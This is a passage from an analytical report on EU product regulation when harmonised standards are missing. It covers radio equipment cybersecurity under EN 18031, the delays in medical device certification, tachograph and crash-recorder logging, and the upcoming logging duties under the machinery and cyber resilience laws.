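The case for postponement was also stronger this time. In 2017 notified bodies had years of experience with radio measurements, but DIGITALEUROPE (2021) warned that they lacked such experience in cybersecurity and would themselves need the standards to assess products. If so, sending makers to a notified body would only have passed the problem of interpreting the rules to that body. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, argued in its *Positionspapier Übergangsfristen* (2023) that testing bodies plan for a steady flow of work and cannot test most of the products on the market by a single date.

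Buyers lost a year of protection as a result. Until August 2025, failing to protect a child's recordings did not put a connected doll in breach of the radio directive, even if the fault was obvious.

### The restrictions on EN 18031

The standards appeared in 2024 as the EN 18031 series. Part 1 covers network protection, part 2 personal data and privacy, and part 3 fraud. The Commission cited all three, with restrictions, in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* of 28 January 2025, six months before the duties began. Its *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains the restrictions.

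| No presumption of conformity for | Parts | Commission's reason | Can the maker still assess its own product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" | 1, 2 and 3 | They explain and give examples but contain no specifications | Yes |
| Products that let the user choose not to set and use a password | 1, 2 and 3 | This leaves the risks around authentication unaddressed | Yes, if the product does not offer that choice |
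| Toys and childcare equipment without parental or guardian control | 2 | Some of the permitted kinds of access control may be incompatible with parental control | Yes, if the product ensures parental or guardian control |
| The criteria for assessing secure updates | 3 | None of the listed methods is enough on its own to protect financial assets | No, wherever the clause on updates applies |

The restriction on explanatory sections changes nothing in practice. The restrictions on passwords and parental control allow makers to self-assess if they choose the safer design. EN 18031 allows a maker to let users go without a password, but the Commission denied the presumption of conformity to products that do this. It could do so in a few lines of a legal act, without sending the standard back and waiting for a new version.

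A maker cannot avoid the restriction on updates by changing a product's design. The standard lists digital signatures, secure communication and access control as ways to protect an update, plus a category for other methods. A connected card reader that combined all three named methods would still need assessment by a notified body, because the restriction removes the presumption of conformity from the assessment criteria themselves. When the Commission issued its guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to assess cybersecurity under the directive.

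This arrangement gives inspectors some help. An inspector can check whether a camera can rely on the standard for its passwords by setting it up and seeing whether it works without a password. It would be much harder to argue about "safeguards" for privacy. If a product has gone to a notified body because of its update method, the inspector has the certificate and the maker's file, but no agreed list of what is sufficient.

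### Logs under EN 18031

EN 18031 also contains one of the few detailed sets of logging requirements in a cited European standard. They appear in parts 2 and 3, not in the part on networks. Part 2 covers events inside the equipment that matter for protecting personal data, and part 3 covers those that matter for protecting financial assets. A failed login could be either.

Separate requirements cover whether the equipment needs a logging mechanism, whether the log survives a loss of power, how many events it must be able to keep, and what time information it attaches to them. The standard has no single list of events for every product. The maker has to work out which events are relevant to each one, since a fitness watch and a payment terminal, for example, handle different things of value.

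The assessor decides whether a requirement applies by following a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no questions about the equipment. Each path ends in "not applicable", "pass" or "fail". The answers come first from the maker's documentation, which describes the equipment and the data or functions that need protection, and justifies any claim that a requirement does not apply. The assessor then examines the equipment to check that the documentation is complete and that the mechanism works as described.

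Two assessors who use the same decision tree will ask the same questions, but they may disagree about the answers, particularly about which events are relevant. A maker that leaves a sensitive function out of its description can also make the log look more complete than it is. The functional check is meant to catch such omissions.

None of the restrictions is specific to the logging requirements, although the presumption of conformity does not cover their explanatory sections. A maker can therefore assess its product's logging itself if it applies the standard in full and no other restriction requires a notified body to assess the product.

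### Since August 2025

The cybersecurity duties have applied since 1 August 2025, and the citation of EN 18031-1 still carried its restrictions that December. Official evidence on enforcement is slow to appear. Member states must report to the Commission on the directive at least every two years. Their 2025 reports were due in June, seven weeks before the duties began, and the next are due by June 2027. The Commission's review is due by June 2028.

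It is too early to say whether authorities can prove breaches of the new duties or mostly pursue missing paperwork. The password duties should produce the first clear cases, since an inspector can check compliance in minutes. Findings on logs will probably take longer, because the inspector first has to settle which events the equipment should have recorded. The Cyber Resilience Act will later extend cybersecurity duties to digital products in general, which leaves little time to learn from the radio rules on their own.

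## Medical devices: common specifications, guidance and repeated extensions, 2017 to 2026

Under the medical device rules, a product's risk class determines whether it needs a notified body, regardless of which standards the maker follows, whereas a maker under the radio rules can usually do without one by following cited standards in full. A missing standard therefore doesn't send more medical devices to notified bodies, but it can make each assessment slower and harder to predict. For medical devices, the EU has used all five responses to a standards gap since 2017, often several at once.

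Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), covers products from bandages and wheelchairs to pacemakers. Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR) covers in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on blood and other samples taken from the body. The Parliament and the Council adopted both in April 2017. They wanted tighter control partly because a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. The MDR was due to apply from 26 May 2020, but legislators postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The IVDR has applied since 26 May 2022.

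On the day the MDR began to apply, the Commission had not cited any standards under it. Well over 200 standards supported the old directives, but their citation under those directives gave no presumption of conformity with the new regulation. Makers of most class I devices, the lowest risk class, had to meet the new requirements from the first day without cited standards. They included wheelchair makers, who assess their own products. Most makers of riskier devices could keep selling for a time under certificates issued under the old directives.

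### The request that CEN and CENELEC declined

Three years after the MDR became law, the European Commission formally requested standards for both the MDR and the IVDR in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 15.5.2020 on a standardisation request* (2020). CEN and CENELEC rejected the request on 16 June, and Medtech Insight wrote in *What Next For Standards As CEN/CENELEC Reject MDR/IVDR Commission Request?* that the timetable now looked untenable even for the most urgent standards.

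BSI's *Developments in the standardization request for harmonized standards* explains that CEN and CENELEC objected mainly to the conditions on the standards' content. The Commission wanted each standard to cover only the regulations' legal requirements and to use the same definitions as the regulations. But most European device standards are adopted from international ones, which are written for manufacturers who sell the same infusion pump in Europe, Japan and the United States. CEN and CENELEC could not cut an international standard down to the EU's requirements, or change its definitions, without creating a separate European version.

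The Commission circulated a new draft that autumn and adopted it on 14 April 2021, six weeks before the MDR began to apply. It covered revisions to 201 existing standards and 27 new standards over three years, according to Mezher (2021), in *MDR/IVDR*, and this time the standards bodies accepted it. Nearly nine in ten of the standards already existed in some form, so the gap was mostly one of legal recognition, as it had been for radio equipment in 2017.

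*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) cited the first five harmonised standards for the MDR, seven weeks after the regulation's start date. They cover sterilisation and biological safety, which matter for many devices, but a manufacturer can't use them to show that a ventilator alarm is loud enough.

Progress since then has been slow. The Commission amended the request in 2023 and 2024. By October 2024, the request listed 277 items for the MDR and 49 for the IVDR. The Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024) counted 26 cited standards under the MDR, or 9% of those requested, and 15 under the IVDR, or 31%. The request runs until December 2028.

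The Commission has added to the MDR list several times since that count. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2078* (European Commission, 2025) covered surgical clothing, face masks and sterilisers, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/193* (European Commission, 2026) covered neurosurgical implants and clinical investigations, among other subjects. Further decisions followed in April and June 2026, and the European Commission (2026) drafted another in July. Many of these citations replace older versions and so do not add to the total.

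Manufacturers also need time and money to adopt a new version of a standard. In June 2026 the European Commission gave them five years to move from the 2021 edition of the standard on label symbols to its successor, because industry had shown that the change would be expensive and slow. Having many cited standards would therefore also create work for manufacturers, though few would prefer to have none.

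The Commission's 2024 explanation for the delay was more self-critical than its account of the radio standards six years earlier. It named its own "long and complex procedures" for citing standards and problems with the consultants who check drafts. It also blamed a shortage of experts in the CEN and CENELEC committees, the link to international standards, and rulings of the Court of Justice.

### Common specifications

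Article 9 of each regulation lets the Commission adopt common specifications where no harmonised standard exists, where the relevant standards are insufficient, or where there is a public health concern to address. The Commission must first consult the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of experts from the national authorities. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power.

Following a common specification brings the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard, but departing from one is harder. A manufacturer must comply with it unless it can "duly justify" that its own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well. An alternative therefore has to match the specification, not just meet the law's general requirement, which makes the specification close to binding.

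Tests for HIV in donated blood show how common specifications help an inspector. These tests belong to class D, the highest risk class for diagnostics, and Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107 sets common specifications for them. A maker must try a first-line test on at least 400 samples that are positive for HIV-1, and the test must detect them all. The maker must also try it on at least 5,000 blood donors and reach a specificity of at least 99.5%, which allows 25 false positives in 5,000. If a test produces 40, the authority can point to the specified figure and the maker has to justify the departure, whereas under the diagnostics regulation alone the authority would have to argue about what level of performance is suitable.

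The Commission adopted these specifications in July 2022, about six weeks after the IVDR began to apply, and they became obligatory only in July 2024. It could produce them fairly quickly because the old diagnostics directive already had common technical specifications, from 2002, for several of the same infections. The drafters of the Low Voltage Directive could also draw on existing technical work.

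Laboratories also have to check tests against a specification, and the specification was in place well before all the intended checks were. EU reference laboratories, which verify the performance of class D tests and examine samples of each batch, have been available since 1 October 2024. By February 2026, certificates covered 767 devices in categories with a designated EU laboratory, but those laboratories had batch testing in operation for only 193. These figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed every notified body for the Commission. Notified bodies also reported 391 batches tested by other means, such as independent laboratories.

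The common specifications for cleaning and sterilising single-use devices for reuse were ready on time. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1207, adopted in August 2020, covers hospitals that reprocess such devices themselves or have an outside firm do it. Under the MDR, the relevant harmonised standards and national rules would have applied if the Commission had missed its deadline.

Almost nobody has used the common specifications for reprocessing. One notified body had issued eight certificates to firms that take on a manufacturer's full responsibilities for reprocessed devices, but no notified body had issued a certificate under the provision for reprocessing to the common specifications. The most likely reason is that the MDR allows reprocessing only where national law permits it, and many countries don't permit it, which the specifications cannot change.

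The remaining use of common specifications is for products that have no medical purpose but carry risks similar to those of medical devices, such as coloured contact lenses, wrinkle fillers and lasers for hair removal. The MDR lists these products in Annex XVI but applies to them only once their common specifications apply. Their makers also cannot use an equivalent solution in place of the specifications.

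The Commission was supposed to adopt these specifications by 26 May 2021 but did so on 1 December 2022, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346. They took effect on 22 June 2023. No manufacturer faced the duty before the specifications were ready, because the legislators had made the duty depend on them. However, the delay left buyers without the MDR's protection. For two years after the MDR began to apply, it did not cover fillers sold purely for cosmetic use, although doctors understood the risks of injecting them. Transitional rules then gave many existing products until the end of 2028 or 2029 to comply. In February 2026, 39 of the 52 notified bodies designated under the MDR had issued no certificates for these products.

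### Guidance from the coordination group

The MDCG has published more than a hundred guidance documents on subjects such as which software counts as a medical device and how much clinical evidence an older product needs. Like the Blue Guide, they are not binding.

In practice, makers find the MDCG's guidance hard to ignore. The MDR requires notified bodies to take it into consideration, and the national authorities that approve it also supervise those bodies. A maker may choose another method, but its notified body will want to know why. The guidance therefore has more practical force than the Blue Guide has for a toy maker that assesses its own product.

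The group also issued guidance on the missing standards. A 2023 draft revision of its *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* expanded the discussion of the "state of the art" and added sections on common specifications and on rulings of the Court of Justice. When the Commission presented the finished revision in October 2024, it suggested mapping the work of the standards committees against that of the MDCG to avoid duplication, since scarce experts had apparently been writing about the same subjects for both.

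By late 2022, many certificates issued under the old directives were close to expiry, and notified bodies had not finished the replacements. Authorities could easily prove that a device had no valid certificate, unlike most breaches when standards are not ready, but they had good reason not to take it off the market. Article 97 of the MDR lets an authority give a maker time to correct a breach if the device poses no unacceptable risk. In December 2022 the MDCG published an enforcement paper with a common approach to using this article for devices whose new certificates were late. Makers could not fully rely on the paper, because each authority still had to decide whether to apply it.

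### Uncited standards as evidence of the state of the art

The MDR requires makers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which roughly means what experts currently accept as good practice, not necessarily the most advanced technology available. Uncited international standards could therefore serve as evidence of good practice in the assessment.

ISO 13485, on quality management, is the clearest case. It sets out how a device company should control its designs, suppliers, production and complaints. Companies had used the 2016 edition for years, yet for the first seven months of the MDR, following it gave no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/6* (2022) cited it in January 2022 with an amendment. The amendment added annexes matching the standard's clauses to the articles of the regulations, without changing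 the standard's requirements. A company already following the standard could therefore gain the presumption without changing anything, at least for the requirements the annexes listed as covered.

ISO 14971, on risk management, went through the same process and was cited in May 2022. A maker that follows it lists the ways its device could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, reduces the risks, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria the maker sets itself. An assessor can check that the maker followed those criteria but may still think them too generous, and the standard gives no figure that would settle the disagreement.

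Software makers have waited longest for the Commission to cite their main standard. IEC 62304 covers how they develop and maintain device software. It sorts software into three classes by the worst injury a failure could contribute to, and requires more documentation and testing in the higher classes. The Commission had cited it under the old directives but had not cited it under the MDR by October 2024. Notified bodies generally expected makers to follow it anyway or explain what they had done instead. The MDR helped by requiring makers to follow the state of the art in software development and to consider the development life cycle and risk management, which are close to the subjects the standard covers.

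Device makers treated IEC 62366-1, a standard for designing and testing devices so that people use them correctly, in much the same way. The standard could serve as a model for testing human oversight of AI.

These standards worked as substitutes because the industry already agreed on them. They mostly describe a process, and an assessor can check from records whether a company followed it. Those records are much weaker evidence that the resulting device is safe enough. An assessor who doubts that it is safe enough has to go back to the text of the regulation, whether or not the standard has been cited.

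### Notified bodies and waiting times

About 20 notified bodies held a designation under the MDR when it began to apply. By February 2026 there were 52, and 19 under the IVDR, with most of the latter designated for both. The surveys of notified bodies for the Commission give these running totals:

| Date | MDR applications | MDR certificates | IVDR applications | IVDR certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
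| May 2021 | 2,721 | 340 | 345 | 11 |
| April 2022 | 6,188 | 1,069 | 648 | 125 |
| March 2023 | 10,818 | 2,951 | 950 | 331 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 | 1,747 | 940 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 3,418 | 2,318 |

The difference between applications and certificates does not show how many devices are waiting, because one application can lead to several certificates, the MDR total includes 9,724 applications to change existing certificates, and some notified bodies changed how they count. Even so, 340 certificates in the month the MDR took effect was very few for a law covering hundreds of thousands of products.

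RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued* reports that the number of certificates issued by Team-NB's members, who make up most notified bodies, rose by only 45% in 2025 after doubling in 2024. These figures appear to be based on running totals. The members' annual output fell only slightly, from about 5,600 certificates in 2024 to about 5,200 in 2025.

An applicant can expect to wait well over a year for a certificate. In the February 2026 survey, the Austrian institute found that makers signed a contract within two months of applying in 65% of cases, but 1,325 files took more than six months to reach that stage. The assessment that follows typically took 13 to 18 months at 62% of notified bodies when the certificate covered only the maker's quality system. When the body also had to examine the product's design, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months,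 31% took 19 to 24, and 10% took more than 24.

Manufacturers account for part of that time. In an earlier survey round, summarised in IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*, files spent 58% of the process with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body. Incomplete files are one reason. In 2026, only 14 of the 52 notified bodies reported that more than half of the MDR submissions they received were complete. The bodies have an interest in describing their customers as badly prepared, but they have made this complaint consistently since 2022.

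Notified bodies had refused 989 MDR applications by February 2026, about 3% of the total. The most common reasons were that the device fell outside the body's designation or that the application was incomplete. Notified bodies cited their own lack of resources in only 30 cases. That figure understates the shortage, because an overloaded body can instead take longer or discourage manufacturers from applying.

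### Three extensions

Legislators extended the transitional periods three times after the MDR began to apply. Each extension covered devices that were already lawful under the old directives. A new device still had to meet the new rules before its first sale.

| Law | Devices | Earlier deadline | New deadline, by risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation (EU) 2022/112, January 2022 | Diagnostics needing a notified body for the first time | May 2022 | May 2025 to May 2027 |
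| Regulation (EU) 2023/607, March 2023 | Devices with old certificates, or moved to a higher risk class | May 2024 | End of 2027 or 2028 |
| Regulation (EU) 2024/1860, June 2024 | Diagnostics | May 2025 to May 2027 | End of 2027 to end of 2029 |

The 2022 law came four months before the IVDR's start date, and without it many tests would have become illegal to sell. The old directive required a notified body for roughly 8% of diagnostics, and the IVDR requires one for about 80%. Only a handful of bodies held an IVDR designation at the time.

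Legislators attached conditions to the extensions they granted in 2023 and 2024. To use the extra time under the MDR, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract by 26 September 2024. The manufacturer also had to run a quality system that met the new rules, and could not significantly change the device's design or purpose. The 2024 law set similar conditions for diagnostics, with the first application deadline in May 2025.

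The conditions seem to have worked. MDR applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between surveys with comparable data. IVDR applications had their largest increase, 688, between February and June 2025. Both periods included an application deadline. An unconditional extension might have let many manufacturers put off the work again, as radio manufacturers did by using their old directive until its last day.

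The extensions left inspectors applying two sets of rules to older products. The MDR governed monitoring after sale, incident reporting and market surveillance, but the products' design still had to meet only the old directives, for which inspectors had a long list of cited standards. Inspectors most clearly lacked standards when checking new class I products, which had no transitional period and, in most cases, no notified body's certificate to consult.

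### What the missing standards caused

The Commission told national authorities in 2024 that the shortage of harmonised standards was "one of the most significant problems" in applying the two regulations, especially for manufacturers and notified bodies. That is strong testimony from an institution partly responsible for the shortage. But several facts suggest that the shortage did not cause most of the delay.

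A device's risk class determined whether it needed a certificate, and the new regulations had moved many products into higher classes. The same number of devices would have needed certificates even if the Commission had cited all 277 standards in 2021. Existing notified bodies also had to apply for designation again under stricter rules, which is why so few were ready. The legislators attributed the three extensions mainly to the bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' lack of preparation.

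Stricter clinical evidence rules added work that no technical standard could have removed. Makers of implants and other high-risk devices generally have to run clinical investigations. A cited standard can describe how to run a trial, but the company still has to recruit patients and follow them for years. To rely on a competitor's data instead, the maker of a new implant now needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical file, and few competitors would agree to that.

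Class D diagnostics allow a rough comparison, because many of them had detailed common specifications. By February 2026 there were 722 certificates for 1,191 class D applications, or 61 per hundred, compared with 72 per hundred for all other diagnostics. This shows only that a specification was not enough to make certification fast. It doesn't show whether missing technical detail was the main obstacle, because class D tests also face the most demanding checks, not all of them have a specification, and applications don't match certificates one to one.

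Missing standards probably did the most harm in ways the surveys don't measure. Without a presumption of conformity, a maker had to explain its choice of method, and two notified bodies could ask for different evidence about the same kind of device. This uncertainty may account for some of the incomplete files, although the MDR lists in detail what a technical file must contain. On this evidence, the lack of standards made assessments more expensive and less consistent, but most of the wait came from reclassification, clinical evidence and a shortage of assessors.

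### The reform proposed in December 2025

Industry had complained for years that the rules were driving products off the market. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited by RAPS, found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the regulations. This supports the complaint but doesn't measure the harm to patients, since a company may drop a duplicate model or the only catheter small enough for a newborn. Doctors were particularly worried about devices for children and for rare diseases, where sales are too small to cover the cost of certification.

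Weak safety checks and unavailable devices could both harm patients, so the European Patients' Forum, an umbrella group for patient organisations, has pressed for strong safety rules and continued access to devices. The repeated extensions served access better than safety. They kept existing devices on sale, but patients must wait until 2027 or later for the stricter assessment that legislators promised after the implant scandal.

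The Commission published its reform proposal, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025. According to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the classification of certain devices, end the fixed five-year recertification cycle, create routes for breakthrough products and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable. These changes mostly address the certification workload, which fits the evidence on which steps took the most time. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reported that the industry association MedTech Europe broadly supported the changes for diagnostics and wanted some of them strengthened.

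The European Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal and added its own changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November 2026, Parliament was expected to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026). The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December, and it and Parliament still have to agree on a final text.

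TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, responded the same day. In *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomed some of the Council's changes but warned that fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI would leave gaps in protection. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has a financial interest in the outcome. It proposed instead reducing the assessment burden and costs only for makers with a proven record of quality and safety.

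## Earlier EU duties to keep logs: vehicles, machinery and connected products

EN 18031's logging requirements for radio equipment are recent, but EU law has required vehicles to record their own operation for decades. A 1985 regulation covered the recorders in lorries and coaches. Lawmakers specify the vehicle data themselves, including how many readings a second a device must take. For machinery and connected products, they state the purpose of the record or the kind of activity it must cover, and leave the format to manufacturers and standards committees. A format fixed in law takes the place of a cited standard, so the vehicle rules give some idea of how much inspectors gain when the required contents of a log are not in dispute.

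### Tachographs

A tachograph records how long the driver of a lorry or coach has driven and rested. EU rules generally allow nine hours of driving a day and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. Tachograph records show whether drivers have complied. *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) lists what a digital tachograph must record: distance and speed, time, certain positions, the driver's identity and activity, checks, calibrations and repairs, and "events and faults". An event is an abnormality that may come from attempted fraud, so the device also logs possible signs of tampering.

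The European Commission sets the detail in precise technical annexes, which are binding law. Under an amendment to them, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023), the device stores the countries, the position and its accuracy, the date and time, the odometer reading, the driver's card number and a flag for whether the satellite position is authentic at each border crossing. If the device's clock differs from satellite time by more than three seconds plus the clock's permitted drift, the device logs a "time conflict".

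Much of the 2014 regulation is about tampering. A manufacturer needs a certificate that the device is secure, another that it works, and a third that it works with other tachographs and cards. A single laboratory under the Commission's authority issues the third. Only approved workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair a tachograph. They seal it, and a workshop must inspect it at least every two years. Member states must audit at least 10% of the workshops each year without warning. It is illegal to falsify the data or to have a device on the vehicle that could be used to falsify it.

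Smart cards control who can read the record. An inspector's card gives access to the stored data, while a haulier's card gives access to the data the haulier has locked as its own. Drivers must carry their card and any manual records and printouts for the current day and the previous 56. Hauliers must keep printouts for at least a year. As a lorry drives past, a newer tachograph can also send an officer a short list of warning signs by radio, such as the latest attempted security breach or the longest power cut. The officer may then stop the lorry, but the regulation forbids automatic fines based on the signal alone.

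The Parliament and the Council also made it hard for the duties to start before the specifications were ready. They set several start dates a fixed period after the Commission's detailed rules took effect, and kept the old specifications in force until new ones replaced them. They later tied the start of the medical device rules for cosmetic fillers and similar products to specifications in much the same way.

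This approach was slow. The legislators adopted the regulation in February 2014, but "smart" tachographs, which record positions by satellite, became compulsory in new vehicles only in June 2019. In 2021 and 2022, only about 2% of vehicles checked at the roadside had one, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024).

### The satellite service that was late in 2023

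Even when the start date was linked to the specification, a duty could begin too early if the specification relied on something unfinished. From 21 August 2023, newly registered vehicles needed a second version of the smart tachograph, which was meant to check that its satellite signals were genuine. Without that check, someone with a suitable transmitter might feed the device a false position. The check depended on an authentication service from Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and that service was still in public testing. The Commission told the transport news site Trans.INFO that the service would not be available before December 2023, but kept the August deadline.

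In May 2023 the European Commission created a category of "transitional" tachographs, which had to treat every valid satellite position as authentic and mark it "authenticated". The matching symbol on their printouts meant only that the device had assumed the position was genuine. Makers had to tell the Commission which software versions worked this way, and the Commission had to publish the list, so an inspector could in principle find out whether a device had authenticated a position or only assumed it was genuine.

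The transitional devices still had other safeguards, such as logging signs of jamming and comparing the distance between satellite positions with the odometer reading. Makers could later update the software to use the real service, but the Commission left open whether it would require them to.

The same amendment fixed a drafting problem. Under the earlier rules, authorities could not approve the new devices before 21 August 2023, the day new vehicles had to have them. The amendment let approvals start on 25 May.

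Supply was still limited. At one point in the rollout, only two manufacturers had approval for the new version, according to *smart tachograph 2*, a guide from Ireland's Road Safety Authority. Norway, which applies the EU rules, would not penalise missing devices in national transport until 30 September 2023, Trans.INFO reported. Norwegian authorities said this was in line with the EU's discussions with member states, according to the same report. The satellite service was delayed further, to October 2024 at the earliest, according to a later Trans.INFO report.

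The Commission gave full approval to tachographs that marked positions as authentic without checking them, so the authenticity flag carried no information. Approving them kept the start date, and inspectors got the other new data, such as border crossings, on time. With EN 18031, by contrast, the Commission withheld legal effect from the weak parts of the standard.

### What tachograph checks found

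Member states must check at least 3% of drivers' working days and report the results every two years, so there are far more enforcement figures for tachographs than for most products. In 2021 and 2022 they checked 111.7 million working days, or 4.7% of the total, and found about 3.03 million offences, according to the European Commission's *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024).

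Breaches of the limits on driving, breaks and rest made up 51% of these offences. Another 27% were offences over driving-time records, 12% concerned faulty, misused or manipulated equipment, and 10% concerned records of other work. Officers therefore proved around 1.5 million breaches of the limits themselves over two years, as well as offences involving records and equipment.

Manipulation and misuse made up 6% of roadside offences, up from 4% in the previous two years. If that percentage applies to the EU total, there were roughly 90,000 cases. The share was 35% in the Netherlands and 39% in Malta, but Malta's figure is unreliable because it reported only 22 vehicles by type of tachograph. These figures include only the cases that officers detected, and successful manipulation is designed to be hard to find.

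Equipment offences found at company premises rose from 26,926 to 192,810. This probably reflects changes in checking as much as in behaviour. The Netherlands, where equipment offences made up more than half of all offences found at premises, nearly tripled the number of working days it checked and moved most of its checks from the roadside to company premises.

Missing driving-time records made up 35% of the offences at company premises. In *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024), the European Commission took this as a sign that firms have trouble storing the data properly. Even a good recorder in a lorry is of limited use if the haulier loses the data downloaded from it.

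An entry in a fixed format can also be false. The tachograph records driving automatically, but the driver selects other activities with a switch. According to the Commission's main report, drivers often record unloading as rest. Such an entry has the right format and a valid time, so an inspector needs other evidence, such as delivery papers, to show that it is false.

Enforcement varied widely between countries. Officers found 0.08 offences per 100 working days checked in Latvia and 12.40 in Cyprus, about 155 times as many, although both countries apply the same rules to the same kind of data. Some of the gap may come from how authorities choose whom to check. Romania checked 21.3% of working days, by far the highest share, and found only 0.18 offences per 100 checked. The Dutch rate rose from 2.73 to 11.80 in two years, which is hard to explain by drivers' behaviour alone. The Commission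 concluded that national practices needed to be aligned.

Reading the data also takes people and equipment. The number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of reading devices fell from about 13,000 to 8,336. The device count may be incomplete, since Romania and Slovenia reported none. Still, the Commission saw a continuing decline in enforcement capacity.

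### Crash recorders in cars and vans

Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on vehicle safety, requires cars and vans to have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of information around a crash. The technical requirements come from *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), through which many countries agree common vehicle rules.

The UN regulation lists many data elements, most with a time window, range and accuracy. For the five seconds before a crash, the recorder must store speed, braking, accelerator position and steering twice a second, with speed accurate to 1 km/h. For up to a quarter of a second afterwards, it normally stores the vehicle's change in velocity 100 times a second. It also stores whether functions such as automatic emergency braking and assisted steering were off, faulty, on or intervening. An investigator can therefore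 tell whether the driver or the car was steering just before the impact.

Recording starts when the car's velocity changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or a pedestrian protection system fires. The memory must hold at least three events. Newer events can overwrite older ones, but the recorder locks the data if an airbag fires. The recorder must be impossible to switch off, and its data must survive the official crash tests.

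The recorder does not store the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's identity or the date and time. It stores how many times the car had been switched on at the time of the crash, and the download also includes the total at the time of download. An investigator can compare the two counts to tell whether someone has switched the car on since the crash.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) added rules on access and security. The data must be available through the car's standard diagnostic port, or directly from the recorder if the port no longer works, but not wirelessly. Makers must protect the data against manipulation and must not make it available with anything that identifies a person. The stated purpose is road safety research, so the recorder does not serve as evidence against drivers in the way a tachograph does.

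These rules applied to new types of vehicle from 6 July 2022, three months after the Commission published them, and to all new cars and vans from 6 July 2024. The short notice mattered less because the UN text had been in the Official Journal since July 2021. As with electrical goods in 1973, the EU could rely on existing technical work.

There was still no standard protocol for retrieving the data, so each manufacturer had to explain its own method to the approval authority and, if the authority asked, to makers of diagnostic tools. Rules on what a record must contain do not ensure that everyone can read it with the same equipment.

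### Machinery from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the rules that developed from the 1989 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its essential requirements in Annex III include logging for the first time.

A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. Its control system must also log data about interventions and each version of safety software installed after the machine goes on sale. This log must remain available for five years after the installation.

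A further duty covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" (roughly, those that use machine learning) that can work with some autonomy. These systems must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and the data must be kept for one year. Both kinds of record are kept only to show that the machine conforms if a national authority makes a reasoned request for them.

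A warehouse robot might use a camera to decide whether something in its path is a person. Its maker could record only the time of each emergency stop, or also record how the software classified the object and with what confidence. The maker could also keep the images, which would take up a lot of storage over a year and show the people who work there. All three are data on a safety-related decision, and the regulation does not specify which is enough. An inspector who gets only a list of stops can't check the cases that matter most, in which the robot should have stopped but did not.

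The regulation also leaves some doubt about who keeps the data. It sets requirements for the machine's design, but the factory or warehouse that uses the machine may be the only one with access to its memory. The tachograph rules, by contrast, give separate duties to the manufacturer, the haulier and the driver.

The software version log is much easier to check than the record of decisions, because an inspector can compare its version numbers and installation dates with the maker's release history. So even within this law, inspectors should need a standard far more for the record of decisions.

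In January 2025, two years before the regulation's start date, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support it. CENELEC took on a new standard, EN 50742, on protection against corruption, meaning interference with a machine's software or data that could make it dangerous. The standard relates most closely to the log of interventions, so it will probably help less with the record of decisions.

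If a standard for these logs is late, most machines can still go on sale, because their makers may assess them without a notified body. Machines whose safety functions use self-evolving software always need a notified body, and without a standard that body will have to decide what counts as a sufficient record of decisions. The EU has since decided to move some AI requirements into machinery law, so these bodies will have more to interpret.

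### Connected products

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products with software or a data connection, from door locks to operating systems. Logging is one item in its list of security requirements. Where the requirement applies, based on the maker's own risk assessment, a product must record and monitor "relevant internal activity", including access to data, services or functions and changes to them, and the user must be able to opt out.

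The act does not specify which events to log, what format to use or how long to keep the log. For a connected door lock, a failed attempt to open the door from an unknown phone is surely relevant. Every ordinary opening is also access to a function, but a full record of openings shows when the residents come and go. The opt-out protects the residents, but it also means that an empty log does not necessarily indicate a breach. An inspector would have to test whether the product records anything when logging is on.

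Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning due within 24 hours. Its logging duty applies only from 11 December 2027, together with its other product requirements. For the fifteen months in between, makers must report attacks on their products, but the act does not yet require those products to keep the logs that would help to detect the attacks. Radio equipment under EN 18031 is a partial exception.

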